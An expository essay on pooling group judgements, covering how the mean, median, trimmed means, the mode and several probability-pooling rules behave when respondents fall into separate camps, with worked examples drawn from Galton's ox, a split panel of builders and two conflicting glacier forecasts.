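# Pooling divergent group judgements: when an aggregate is one consensus and when it hides several

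## What is a pooled judgement supposed to measure?

A pooled judgement, or aggregate, is the single answer that a rule computes from many people's answers. Pollsters average surveys, review sites reduce thousands of star ratings to one figure, and engineers who train image classifiers often treat the label that most annotators chose as the right one. People pool answers because individuals make mistakes, and in a large enough group many of the mistakes offset each other. This reasoning assumes that everyone is answering the same question and that the question has one answer. Often one of these assumptions is false. Respondents may fall into camps, groups whose answers follow a shared pattern that differs from everyone else's. A rule such as averaging will still return one number, and that number won't show that the camps exist.

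### Galton's ox

The standard example is a weight-guessing competition at a cattle show in Plymouth. Visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed, and the best guesses won prizes. In *Vox Populi*, the statistician Francis Galton (1907) discarded 13 defective or illegible cards and took the median of the remaining 787 guesses, which was 1207 lb. The dressed ox weighed 1198 lb, so the median was 9 lb (0.8%) too high. By Galton's table, about nine in ten competitors had done worse.

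Galton's published figures contain some errors. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) found from the worksheets that the median guess was 1208 lb and the ox weighed 1197 lb, a miss of 11 lb. The mean guess, which Galton published only after a reader raised the subject, was 1197 lb, the same as the ox's weight.

Galton was interested in accuracy, but in his reply to that reader, *Ballot Box* (Galton, 1907), he explained that his main point concerned voting. A majority of voters will think any figure other than the middle one too high or too low, so the middle one is the only one that can win a vote. He wanted juries to set damages this way, and councils to set grants of money. Galton's middle card was both an estimate of a weight and the outcome of a vote, and he could check it by weighing the ox. There is no such check on the damages a jury awards, or on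 the answers to many other questions that people now settle by pooling.

Four pooling rules are common. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted by size. The mode is the most common answer, even if well under half of the people gave it. A majority vote, usually on a yes-or-no question, selects the answer that more than half of the voters chose.

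Dietrich and List (2026) explain in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* why the choice between mean, median and mode matters. A mean makes sense only on a non-arbitrary numerical scale. A median needs only an order from low to high, so it works for exam grades, and a mode needs no order. The median also resists extreme answers. *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of Karl Pearson's biography of Galton, records Galton's complaint that averaging gives power to cranks "in proportion to their crankiness". If one more competitor in Plymouth had guessed 1,000,000 lb, the mean would have risen from 1,197 lb to about 2,465 lb, while the median would have moved by half a place in the ranking.

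### Truth plus bias plus noise

Why should the middle or the average of 787 guesses land so near the mark? The usual explanation treats each person's answer as the truth with errors added:

$$x_i = T + B + d_i + e_i$$

Here $T$ is the true value, $B$ is a bias that everybody shares, $d_i$ is person $i$'s own lean, which persists across judgements, and $e_i$ is noise, which varies each time. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) divides the errors of hiring panels and peer reviewers in much the same way.

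Now average $n$ such answers. If the leans and the noise are independent from person to person and centre on zero, the expected squared error of the average is

$$B^2 + \frac{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_e^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_e$ are the typical sizes of the leans and of the noise. The second term shrinks as the group grows and the first does not move at all. In Plymouth the guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, so 787 independent guesses would cut the chance part of the error to $62/\sqrt{787}$, or a little over 2 lb. Since the mean hit the weight to the pound, the shared bias must have been tiny too.

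Averaging does not guarantee an accurate judgement. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) argues that "errors cancel" explains a crowd's accuracy only if people's estimates scatter evenly around the truth, and that ordinary people's estimates do not. The Plymouth crowd that Galton studied may have been unusual. F. H. Perry-Coste, a Cornish reader of *Nature*, objected that most entrants in such competitions were butchers, farmers and other cattle men who competed often and learned from experience, so Galton had recorded the voice of experts and not of the people. Galton doubted this because there were so many entrants and some of their guesses were so wild, but he admitted that he had no facts to settle it.

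Judges can also share part of their bias, for example because they had the same training. If the leans of any two judges correlate at $\rho$, the leans contribute a variance of $\sigma_d^2\,[\rho + (1-\rho)/n]$ to the average, which never falls below $\rho\sigma_d^2$ however many judges there are. Arbuzov calculates that with twelve judges and $\rho = 0.9$, averaging reduces the leans only about as much as it would for 1.1 independent judges. It also cuts the noise to 0.29 of one judge's, so the panel's answer is much steadier than a single judge's but almost as biased.

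We can see how much a set of judgements varies without knowing the right answer, but we can't see whether they are biased. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare judgement to shooting at a target. Someone looking at the back of the target, where the bull's-eye doesn't show, can tell whether the holes are scattered or bunched, but not whether the bunch is in the right place.

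A weaker defence of pooling does not need unbiased people. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) count a crowd as wise if its pooled answer has a smaller expected squared error than the answer of one member picked at random. This standard is easy to meet, and crowds nearly always do, even biased ones. When they re-analysed a sports-betting experiment in which people had made systematically skewed predictions, the crowd was not very accurate but still beat its members. A sharply divided group can also meet the standard. Suppose the truth is 20, half the group says 20 and the other half says 0. The mean is 10, with a squared error of 100, while a random member's squared error averages 200. The crowd counts as wise, even though half its members had the exact answer and nobody gave the pooled figure.

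### One truth, one convention, or several

The ox's weight is an objective truth because it would be the same whatever the crowd believed. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, observe that traditional pooling methods assume either an objective truth or a single intersubjective truth, an answer that is correct only because a group shares it. Their example is who leads a group. If all eight people in an office take their problems to Maria and do what she suggests, she is its informal leader. No further discovery could show that all eight were mistaken, though a newcomer who named the manager instead would be.

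The same equation applies to conventions, with $T$ as the shared answer, and it is simpler in one respect. A bias that everybody shares is part of the convention, whereas it would be an error in judging an ox. The consensus is the answers that remain after removing the effects of individual ignorance, carelessness and habits of response, such as always ticking the high end of a scale. Cultural consensus theory, a family of statistical models from anthropology, estimates these answers from how far people agree.

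Gürkan and Suchow are mainly concerned with cases where people draw on different conventions. Some people may think of an effective leader as authoritative and decisive, while others associate leadership with inclusive, shared decisions. Some regard face tattoos as taboo, while others see them as stylish or as a meaningful expression of identity. Each camp has a shared answer that its members can know well or badly, so error can still be defined, but only relative to the camp. In symbols, $T$ becomes $T_{c(i)}$, where $c(i)$ is person $i$'s camp. An average over everybody then estimates a blend of the camps' answers, weighted by how many people from each camp happened to reply. A larger sample estimates this blend more precisely but doesn't make it anyone's view.

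### Four reasons to disagree

The spread of answers alone is not enough to tell which of these cases applies, because people disagree for several different reasons.

One reason judgements differ is noise. Kahneman and his co-authors mention that when software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, their estimates differed by 71% on average. The task had not changed, so the difference gives no information about it, and averaging the estimates is the right treatment.

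People may also have different information. Two hosts wonder whether a friend will make it to dinner. One knows that the friend's meeting finished early, and the other knows that she has already bought the wine. Each puts the chance at 70%. Someone who knew both facts would go higher, but the average stays at 70%. A good method would combine what the hosts know, since there is no error to cancel. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) tested aggregation methods on four years of geopolitical forecasts, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership within four months. Simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. It treats all disagreement as noise, so it also smooths away what only some forecasters know. More elaborate methods, including prediction markets, did extract some of that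 information.

People can also disagree because they have different models of how the world works. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reports that most households expect a rise in interest rates to push inflation up, whereas most experts expect it to bring inflation down. Households tend to reason that firms will pass on their higher borrowing costs, while experts reason that demand will weaken. People who share a model err in the same direction, so adding respondents does not help. The average of the two camps may well come out near "no change", which neither line of reasoning supports. The question still has an objective answer, and one of the camps can be wrong.

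Galton noticed that the low guesses in his data spread further from the middle than the high ones, and he suggested that competitors might have used a handful of different methods or formulas. Nobody recorded which methods they used. Wallis found that a single lopsided curve with one peak describes the guesses well, so separate camps are not needed to explain the data, although a blend of similar methods could produce the same shape.

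Finally, people may mean different things by the question, or value different things. Two flatmates may agree that the kitchen should be clean when one means an empty sink and the other a scrubbed floor. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, measured how common this is by asking 1,799 Americans questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin. Half of the participants judged animals and half judged politicians. Each saw every question twice, which helps distinguish noise from settled differences. People repeated their own earlier answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only 50% of the time. From the way the answers clustered, the researchers estimated that people hold at least ten to thirty distinct versions of the meaning of even common nouns. Memory may have raised the 88%, since the repeats came within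 one sitting, and the estimated number of versions depends on how much noise the clustering allows for. Most participants overestimated how often others would agree with them.

When people disagree because they mean different things or hold different values, their disagreement is not error that averaging can remove. Averaging can still be useful for a modest aim. *A simple cognitive method to improve the prediction of matters of taste* describes how pooling opinions improves predictions of what other people will enjoy, mainly by reducing variability. For example, how much a restaurant's customers will like a new dish on average is an objective fact, and a mean of ratings is a sensible estimate of it. But that mean does not settle whether the dish is good when half the customers love chilli and half cannot bear it. Character Lab, an education nonprofit, restricts the word "judgement" to questions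 where one can reasonably expect that a correct answer exists and that qualified people will not disagree much. Pooling rules can be applied to any set of numbers, whether or not the question meets this condition.

Having only a group's answers is like looking at Kahneman's target from behind, where the holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not. Two clusters of holes might come from two rifles with differently bent sights aimed at the same bull's-eye, as with the inflation forecasts, or from two teams aiming at different bull's-eyes, as with the face tattoos. In both cases the mean falls between the clusters. When does a pooled number represent something the group believes, when does it represent something true, and when does it represent neither?

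## What do the mean and the median do when a group is split in two?

Ten builders each estimate how many days it will take to repair a damaged bridge. Six think only the deck needs work, and they answer 18, 19, 20, 20, 21 and 22. The other four think the foundations are damaged too, and they answer 78, 79, 81 and 82. The mean is 44 days, which none of the builders believes. The nearest answer, 22, is half that.

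The median is 21.5, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. It looks much better than the mean because it falls inside the larger camp, but one changed answer can move it a long way. If one of the builders who said 20 switches to 80, the camps are level at five each and the median jumps to 50. If the other builder who said 20 also switches, the median rises to 78.5. The same two switches move the mean from 44 to 50 to 56.

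One wild guess about the ox would hardly have moved the median, but the mean is much easier to move. If the builder who said 82 wanted the panel's mean to be 82, he could write 462. Dietrich and List prove that the median of an odd-numbered group never rewards this kind of exaggeration. But the median does move when people cross from one side of it to the other, and when the data have a 56-day gap in the middle, one person crossing can shift it from one side of the gap to the other.

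A median always falls within the range of any camp that holds more than half of the answers. With two well-separated camps, it therefore roughly matches the larger camp's view and gives almost no information about the smaller's. Galton liked the median because it wins a vote, but here the larger camp decides the vote. If a profession is split 60–40, the median of a random panel of 11 falls in the larger camp about 75% of the time, and the median of a panel of 101 does so about 98% of the time.

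When the two camps are the same size, taking the point halfway between the two middle answers is only a convention. Dietrich and List mention some alternatives for even-sized groups, such as always taking the lower middle answer, tossing a coin between the two, or accepting everything in between. After the first switch the middle answers are 22 and 78, so these rules give 22, either 22 or 78 at random, or the whole range from 22 to 78. The last is the least misleading, but it is not much use for planning a repair.

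### Crowd error, individual error and spread

Suppose the repair in fact takes 20 days, so the mean is 24 days out. There is a simple identity connecting this error to the errors of the ten builders. Write $x_i$ for a person's answer, $m$ for the mean and $T$ for the truth. Then

$$x_i - T = (x_i - m) + (m - T).$$

Square both sides and average over all $n$ people. The cross term is $2(m-T)$ times the average of $(x_i - m)$, which is zero because deviations from a mean cancel out. This leaves

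$$(m-T)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-T)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-m)^2.$$

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the answers. The social scientist Scott Page popularised this as the "diversity prediction theorem". For the bridge, the squared errors add up to 10 in the low camp and 14,410 in the high camp, so the average is 1442. The variance is 866, so the crowd's squared error is $1442 - 866 = 576 = 24^2$.

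The derivation uses no facts about the builders. They could be independent or collude, and $T$ could be any number, true or not. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) compares the identity to Pythagoras' theorem. Here the right-angled triangle has shorter sides of 24 and 29.4 and a hypotenuse of 38.

Since a variance can't be negative, the crowd's squared error never exceeds the average squared error of its members. This guarantee is weak because a few people with huge errors can inflate the average. In the bridge example, the mean is further from the truth than six of the ten builders. *Wisdom of crowds* describes a real case where 39 economists forecast US output and about 85% of them beat the mean, because four had made wildly wrong forecasts. In 8,650 such contests, the mean beat most of the forecasters only 66.8% of the time.

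The median does better by this standard, since it always does at least as well as half the group. If the truth lies above the median, everybody below the median is further away, and vice versa. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, compared the two rules over 15,455 contests and found the median hardly more accurate than the mean. The median missed by 19% on average and the mean by 20%, against about 22% for a forecaster picked at random and 15% for the winners. Doing as well as half the group also doesn't prevent a large error. If the bridge repair takes 80 days, the median of 21.5 still beats five of the ten builders but is 58.5 days out.

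The variance and the average individual error can't be varied separately, so the minus sign in front of the variance doesn't prove that more diverse answers make a better crowd, as people sometimes think. If the four pessimists were more pessimistic and answered 98, 99, 101 and 102, the variance would rise from 866 to 1538, but the average squared error would rise by even more, and the crowd's error would grow from 24 to 32 days.

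The data do not support the optimistic reading either. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, asked 105 students to guess the number of candies in a jar, then drew thousands of random subgroups from the guesses. The correlation between a subgroup's spread and its error stayed between −0.005 and 0.07. These subgroups overlap, so they are not independent trials. The economists' contests are independent, or nearly so, and *Wisdom of crowds* found that more spread in them went with somewhat more crowd error (a rank correlation of 0.31 for forecasts of the current quarter).

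### When the truth lies between the camps

Now suppose the foundations are partly damaged and the repair takes 50 days. The ten builders' estimates are off by 30 days on average, but their mean is off by only 6, making it more accurate than any single estimate.

*Intuitions About Combining Opinions* introduced the word "bracketing" for two estimates that fall on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose the estimates are 20 and 80 and the truth is 60. They miss by 40 and 20, or 30 on average, but their mean of 50 misses by only 10 because the errors partly cancel. If the truth is 10, both estimates are too high. They miss by 10 and 70, or 40 on average, and their mean also misses by 40. In absolute error, averaging then does no better than picking one of the two at random. Many participants in the paper's experiments wrongly believed that the mean of two judges' estimates is never more accurate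 than the average judge.

In the original case, where the truth is 20, the estimates barely bracket the answer. The average builder misses by 24.6 days and the mean misses by 24. The whole gain of 0.6 days comes from the two builders who said 18 and 19. Minson and colleagues (2011) point out that averaging helps substantially more when the estimates bracket the answer. Davis-Stober and colleagues show that the most useful judge to add to a crowd is one whose judgements run opposite to everyone else's, even if that judge is less skilled.

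The mean answer to the bridge question, 44 days, is closer to the truth than any builder's answer if the true figure is between 33 and 61 days. If the true figure is below 31 days, all six members of the low camp are closer than the mean, and if it is above 63 days, all four members of the high camp are. So whether averaging two distant camps works well or badly depends almost entirely on whether the truth lies in the gap between them, and the ten answers contain no information about that. We might be able to tell from knowledge of the subject. For example, if foundations like these either fail completely or not at all, we can rule out 44 days in advance.

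Asking more people cannot remove a bias they share. The 105 students guessed 531 candies on average, but the jar held 636. Nobre and Fontanari calculated that one student picked at random was more likely to be within 5% of the right number than the average of 20 or more students was.

### A jury theorem for the median

Is there any reason to expect the median to be right, as opposed to merely hard to distort? Dietrich and List prove a theorem of this kind. It generalises the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, on which a majority of independent voters who are each right more than half the time becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Their version needs three conditions:

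- Independence: once the true value is fixed, one person's answer carries no information about another's.
- Sameness (they call it homogeneity): everyone has the same chance of giving each possible answer.
- Competence: whatever the truth is, each person has a better than even chance of not overestimating it, and also a better than even chance of not underestimating it.

Under these conditions, a larger group's median is at least as likely to be exactly right as a smaller group's, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

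The competence condition is not very demanding, but it does require people to be exactly right now and then, which is possible if they answer in whole days. This is because the chance of answering at or below the truth and the chance of answering at or above it add up to one plus the chance of being exactly right. If someone is right 10% of the time, too low 45% of the time and too high 45% of the time, both chances are 55%. Using a normal approximation, I calculate that the median of 101 such people is exactly right about 69% of the time, and the median of 1,001 more than 99% of the time.

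A group split into two camps breaks the sameness condition and may also break the competence condition. If the repair takes 20 days, a builder who believes that the foundations have gone will almost certainly overestimate the time.

People don't all need to be equally competent. Dietrich and List show that the median of a very large group is still almost certainly right if people are competent *on average*, meaning that the chances of not underestimating and of not overestimating the truth, averaged over the group, both exceed one half. If the ten answers about the bridge are typical of a larger population, that condition fails. Eight of the ten do not underestimate a truth of 20, but only four (18, 19, 20 and 20) do not overestimate it. However many such builders we ask, the median will stay around 21 or 22 instead of settling on 20. Two-thirds of the low camp and none of the high camp avoid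 overestimating, so the low camp would need to make up more than three-quarters of the population for the theorem to apply.

An error of a day or two hardly matters for a bridge, so the median does well in practice here even though it fails the theorem. It does well because the larger camp happens to be right and its members agree closely. If the foundations have failed, the median is wrong by almost two months, and asking more builders only makes that error more certain.

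If a group leans in one direction, we can report a different position in the ranking instead of the median. Dietrich and List note that such quantile rules outperform the median for biased judges, and that the two chances then need only add up to more than 1. For the bridge they add up to 1.2, and the third-lowest answer is indeed 20. But if the foundations have gone, the eighth-lowest answer would be a good choice, so we need to know which camp is right before we can choose a position that corrects for the other.

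Independence is the least realistic condition, because people talk to each other, read the same evidence and work under the same circumstances. Dietrich and List therefore hold all these shared causes fixed as well as the true value, which makes it plausible again that the remaining errors are independent. But competence can then no longer be guaranteed, because some evidence misleads everyone who sees it. So they assume only a *tendency* to be competent. A person's chance of being right may fall below one half in some situations, as long as a chance of, say, 62.5% is at least as probable as one of 37.5%, and likewise for every other pair of chances equally far above and below one half.

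Under that weaker assumption, a larger group's median is still more reliable than a smaller group's, but as the group grows, its reliability approaches a limit below 1 that depends on how often the situation is misleading. For example, if all the builders rely on one inspection report, and such reports are right four times in five, even a thousand builders will be right only about 80% of the time.

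This second theorem still requires sameness, so it doesn't cover camps with different shared causes. Suppose the six optimists read one inspection report and the four pessimists read another. The median of a large panel divided in this proportion will be about as reliable as the report the larger camp read, and it will make no use of the other report.

### Trimming and the most common answer

Analysts often remove extreme answers before averaging, which works well against typing errors and eccentric answers but not here. If we drop the highest and the lowest answer, the mean falls from 44 to 42.5. Dropping two from each end gives 40, and dropping three gives 35.25. We reach the median only when two answers remain.

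Another approach is to drop outliers, but the result depends on the statistical rule used to identify them. One common rule discards answers more than three standard deviations from the mean. The standard deviation is 29.4 days and the furthest answer is 38 days from the mean, so this rule removes nobody. A more robust rule starts from the median instead. Half of the builders are within about 3 days of the median, so we might discard anyone more than five times that distance from it. This removes all four pessimists, who are 40% of the panel, and the mean of the rest is exactly 20.

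The mode is also 20, because two builders gave it and nobody else repeated an answer. Unlike the mean, it is at least a figure that somebody believes. But it rests on two people out of ten. This is how the rules behave as the two builders switch from 20 to 80:

| Rule | Six low, four high | Five and five | Four low, six high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 44 | 50 | 56 |
| Mean without the two lowest and two highest | 40 | 50 | 60 |
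| Median | 21.5 | 50 | 78.5 |
| Mean after the median-based outlier rule | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Mode | 20 | none | 80 |

The mean and the trimmed mean give a compromise that nobody supports. The other three rules give the larger camp's position, and the outlier rule also treats every judgement in the smaller camp as a mistake.

### One wide group or two narrow ones?

The standard deviation that people often publish next to a mean can't show whether the answers are split. A second panel of ten builders might answer 12, 18, 22, 27, 32, 37, 45, 56, 79 and 112. Their mean is 44 and their variance is 866, the same as the first panel's. Yet this is one loose group with a long tail of pessimists, and 44 is a reasonable summary of it.

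The simplest remedy is to plot the answers. The usual formal check is the dip test from Hartigan and Hartigan's *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (1985), which is designed to detect more than one peak. It starts from the cumulative curve, which gives the share of answers at or below each value. If the answers have a single peak, this curve gets steadily steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. Two camps produce a steep climb, a plateau and another steep climb. The test finds the single-peaked curve that fits the data most closely, and the "dip" is the largest vertical gap between that curve and the data's own. Mächler explains in *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations* that the dip for $n$ answers is at least $1/(2n)$ and at most 0.25, which two equal camps reach if everyone within a camp gives the same answer. The dip is about 0.187 for the divided panel and 0.05 for the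 second panel, the lowest value possible with ten answers.

To decide whether a dip is too large to be due to chance, the test compares it with the dips of random samples of the same size from a flat distribution, which is roughly the hardest single-peaked shape to tell apart from two peaks. The bridge is an easy case because the distance between the camps is about forty times the typical scatter within them. Real camps overlap more, so a small sample often can't show whether there is more than one peak. Mächler's example has 63 data points and a p-value of 0.087, which is not quite low enough to reject a single peak.

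With very few answers, the dip test's result can depend on rounding. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, rescaled the dip so that one threshold works for all sample sizes, and compared their version with the original on 117,457 distributions of YouTube users' political leanings. The two versions gave different results in only 450 cases, half of which had eleven users or fewer. In very large samples, a slight irregularity in a plainly single-peaked distribution becomes statistically significant, so they suggest averaging the result over many smaller random subsamples.

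The main alternative is a mixture fit. This means fitting a single bell curve to the answers, then a blend of two, and checking whether the improvement justifies using five parameters instead of two. Mixture fits detect overlapping camps more readily, but they also find camps that don't exist. *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process* (Freeman and Dale, 2012) tested both methods on 17,600 simulated samples. The mixture comparison favoured two groups for 81% of the samples that came from only one. Most of those samples had been deliberately skewed, and two bell curves fit a lopsided hump better than one does. The dip test gave no false alarms, but it missed more than a third of the samples that did contain two groups. Even with 2,000 answers, it could detect two equal groups only if they were about 3 standard deviations apart, and a 5% minority only if it was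 about 7 away.

Their smallest samples had 250 answers, so a panel of ten is well outside what they tested. Fitting five parameters to ten answers is unreliable in any case. Shrinking one of the two curves onto a single answer, such as the 20 that two of the builders gave, can always improve the fit, but it produces a "camp" with no width.

Two equal bell-shaped groups less than 2 standard deviations apart add up to a single hump, however many people answer, so a test for two peaks can't detect them. Finding such camps requires asking the same people more questions, to see whether those who agree about the bridge also agree about the next job.

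## What happens when conflicting probability forecasts are pooled?

The ten builders gave single figures, which don't show how sure they were, as probabilities would. Suppose two engineers inspect the same bridge and estimate the chance that it will have to close within a year. Asha thinks only the deck is worn and puts the chance at 1%. Bram thinks the foundations are failing and puts it at 90%. The three standard rules for pooling probabilities turn these forecasts into about 45%, 23% and 8%, so the council that owns the bridge could reach different decisions depending on which rule it uses.

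### Three ways to pool 1% and 90%

The linear pool is a weighted average. For any event $A$,

$$P(A)=\sum_i w_i\,P_i(A)$$

where $P_i(A)$ is person $i$'s probability and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. With equal weights the engineers get $(0.01+0.90)/2=45.5\%$.

The geometric pool, also called the logarithmic pool, multiplies instead of adding. It works on a list of outcomes of which exactly one will happen, here "closes" and "stays open". For each outcome $\omega$,

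$$P(\omega)=c\,\prod_i P_i(\omega)^{w_i}$$

where $c$ is the constant that makes the results add up to 1. With two people and equal weights, the exponents are square roots. That gives $\sqrt{0.01\times0.90}=0.095$ for closing and $\sqrt{0.99\times0.10}=0.315$ for staying open, and $0.095/(0.095+0.315)$ is about 23%.

The multiplicative pool leaves out the roots:

$$P(\omega)=c\,P_0(\omega)\prod_i P_i(\omega)$$

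$P_0$ corrects for what everybody knew at the start. If it is the same for every outcome, it drops out, and the engineers' pooled probability is $0.009/(0.009+0.099)$, or about 8%.

The two multiplying rules are easier to follow in odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Asha's odds are 1 to 99 and Bram's are 9 to 1. The multiplicative pool multiplies them to get 1 to 11, and the geometric pool takes the square root of that product. The multiplicative pool therefore adds the log-odds, and the geometric pool averages them. Both pooled probabilities are closer to Asha's forecast than to Bram's because odds of 1 to 99 are much further from even than odds of 9 to 1. Bram would have to forecast 99% for either pool to give 50%. If Asha forecast 0%, both pools would give 0% for any forecast from Bram below 100%.

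### What each rule assumes about the evidence

In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) distinguish two kinds of reason for adopting a group probability. A procedural reason is that the pooling rule represents the members fairly, and an epistemic reason is that the result reflects the evidence behind their opinions. They argue that the linear pool has a procedural justification but no epistemic one.

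The procedural case for linear pooling comes from a theorem that Aczél, Wagner and McConway proved in the early 1980s. It requires that the pooled probability of an event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event, and that the pool match the members when they agree on everything. If there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools meet both conditions. The first condition prevents anyone from shifting the group's probability of snow by adding a question about hail. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* (2017) shows that when people give yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities, the same kinds of conditions leave only rules that copy one member.

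The lack of an epistemic justification for averaging becomes clear when an outsider uses it to learn from experts. Suppose a council official would adopt either engineer's figure if she heard only that one, and the midpoint if she heard both. If she asks Bram first, she moves to 90% and knows she will end up halfway between 90% and Asha's figure. A rational person can't expect her own probability to rise or fall on average, so she must expect Asha's figure to be 90% on average. If she asks Asha first, she must likewise expect Bram's figure to equal Asha's on average. Both expectations can hold only if she is certain that the engineers will agree. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) report this result in *Opinion Pooling* and add that many other pooling rules fail the same test.

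Dietrich and List recommend the geometric pool when people have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. If they all agree, the group has no reason to move away from their shared view. When people have different private information, the multiplicative pool is better. Suppose two climate experts each arrive at 90% from separate evidence. Together they know more than either does alone, so the group's probability should be above 90%, and the multiplicative pool gives nearly 99%.

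Anything the experts already shared must count only once, which is the job of $P_0$. For two people who both started from the same probability $\pi$, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the corrected odds as

$$o_1\,o_2\,\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

where $o_1$ and $o_2$ are the two people's odds. The figure of 8% for the bridge therefore assumes that both engineers started from 50%. If they started from 10%, because one in ten bridges of this kind closes in a typical year, the multiplicative pool gives 45%. Bram has then moved much further from the starting point than Asha has.

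Neither kind of information fits engineers with rival models. Asha and Bram may well have read the same inspection report, which seems to favour the geometric pool. But Dietrich and List's argument for that pool covers people who may start from different probabilities but agree on what new information would mean. Asha and Bram don't agree on that, since she would see a new crack in the deck as ordinary wear and he would see it as a sign that a pier is sinking.

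Tammet and colleagues describe a case in which the average is exactly right. Someone asks a question about "Cambridge" whose answer is yes with probability 30% if they mean the English city and 80% if they mean the one in Massachusetts. If both meanings are equally likely, the probability of yes is 55%. Likewise, if exactly one of the engineers' models is correct and each is equally likely to be, the chance of closure is 45.5%.

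The linear pool has an epistemic justification when the weights are the probabilities that each model is right, but the conditions are demanding. The models have to cover all the possibilities, and somebody has to supply the weights. Each engineer's figure must also be what the model implies, not an overall opinion that already allows for the model being wrong. David Keith, a climate researcher, has argued that people shouldn't combine experts like these at all.

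### Two forecasts of a year

The differences between the rules become clearer when people forecast a quantity. Suppose two glaciologists predict the year a glacier will disappear. One expects warm seawater to destroy it from below, and her forecast is a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 2030 and standard deviation 2. The other expects slow melting at the surface, and his forecast is normal with mean 2060 and standard deviation 5.

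The linear pool averages the two curves at each year, so it keeps both peaks. To find its median $m$, write $\Phi(z)$ for the chance that a normal variable falls below $z$ standard deviations from its mean. Then

$$\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-2030}{2}\right)+\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-2060}{5}\right)=\tfrac12.$$

Since $\Phi(z)+\Phi(-z)=1$, the two brackets are equal and opposite, so $5(m-2030)=2(2060-m)$ and $m\approx2038.6$. This median is 4.3 standard deviations from each forecast's mean. The pool puts a probability of about 1 in 20,000 on the two-year window centred on its median.

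The median is also unstable, as it was for the builders. It is 2031.9 if the early forecaster has 60% of the weight and 2055.2 if she has 40%.

Quantile averaging averages the years at a given probability, rather than the probabilities at a given year. The forecasters' 10% points are 2027.4 and 2053.6, which average to 2040.5. Their medians average to 2045 and their 90% points to 2049.5. The point $z$ standard deviations from the mean is $2030+2z$ for one forecaster and $2060+5z$ for the other, and the average is $2045+3.5z$. The result is therefore normal with mean 2045 and standard deviation 3.5, and 85% of its probability lies between 2040 and 2050.

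The geometric pool multiplies the square roots of the two curves. The logarithm of a normal curve is a parabola, and the average of two parabolas is another parabola, so the result is again normal. Its precision (one over the variance) is the average of the two precisions:

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{25}\right)=0.145$$

This gives a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{0.145}\approx2.6$. Its mean weights each forecaster's mean by precision:

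$$\frac{0.25\times2030+0.04\times2060}{0.29}\approx2034.1$$

The multiplicative pool adds the precisions instead of averaging them, so it has the same mean and a smaller standard deviation.

| Pool | Median | Standard deviation | 2025–2035 | 2040–2050 | 2055–2065 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2038.6 | 15.5 | 49% | 1% | 34% |
| Quantile average | 2045 | 3.5 | 0.2% | 85% | 0.2% |
| Geometric | 2034.1 | 2.6 | 63% | 1% | 0% |
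| Multiplicative | 2034.1 | 1.9 | 68% | 0.1% | 0% |

Quantile averaging gives a probability of 85% to a decade that the early forecaster thinks almost impossible and the late forecaster puts at about 2%. The geometric pool's result is just as odd, with 99% on the years before 2040, although the late forecaster puts their chance at about 1 in 30,000. The geometric pool falls so close to the early forecast because the early forecaster is more certain. If both forecasters had a standard deviation of 2, it would peak in 2045.

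*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) explains what each pooling method assumes about disagreement between forecasts. The paper studies how to combine epidemic models, often before any outcome is available to test them against. The linear pool treats the forecasts as alternative possible futures, so it keeps their disagreement as part of the uncertainty. Its variance is the average of the forecasters' variances plus the variance of their means. For the glacier that is $14.5+225=239.5$, almost all of it from the disagreement. Quantile averaging treats each forecast as a noisy copy of one underlying distribution, so it lets high and low forecasts cancel. This is the "truth plus noise" assumption again, applied to whole distributions.

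When that assumption holds, the linear pool is too wide. Howerton and colleagues explain that if several forecasts are well calibrated (events rated at 70% happen about 70% of the time) but not identical, their linear pool is not calibrated. If the forecasters are overconfident and disagree somewhat, however, the extra width can bring the pool closer to calibration. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) calls the quantile average sharper than the linear pool, but cites a 2019 argument that most applications still focus on the linear pool. For the glacier, if one of the two mechanisms is right and nobody knows which, the linear pool is correct and its width is appropriate, but its median and mean are still useless as summaries.

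### Extremising

Averaged probabilities tend to be too close to 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* attributes this partly to forecasters knowing different things and partly to the probability scale ending at 0% and 100%. To see the effect of the scale, suppose the evidence justifies 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. One forecaster overestimates the odds by a factor of four and says 98.7%, and another underestimates them by the same factor and says 82.6%. Their average is 90.7%, because there is less room for error above 95% than below it. Averaging the log-odds instead gives exactly 95%.

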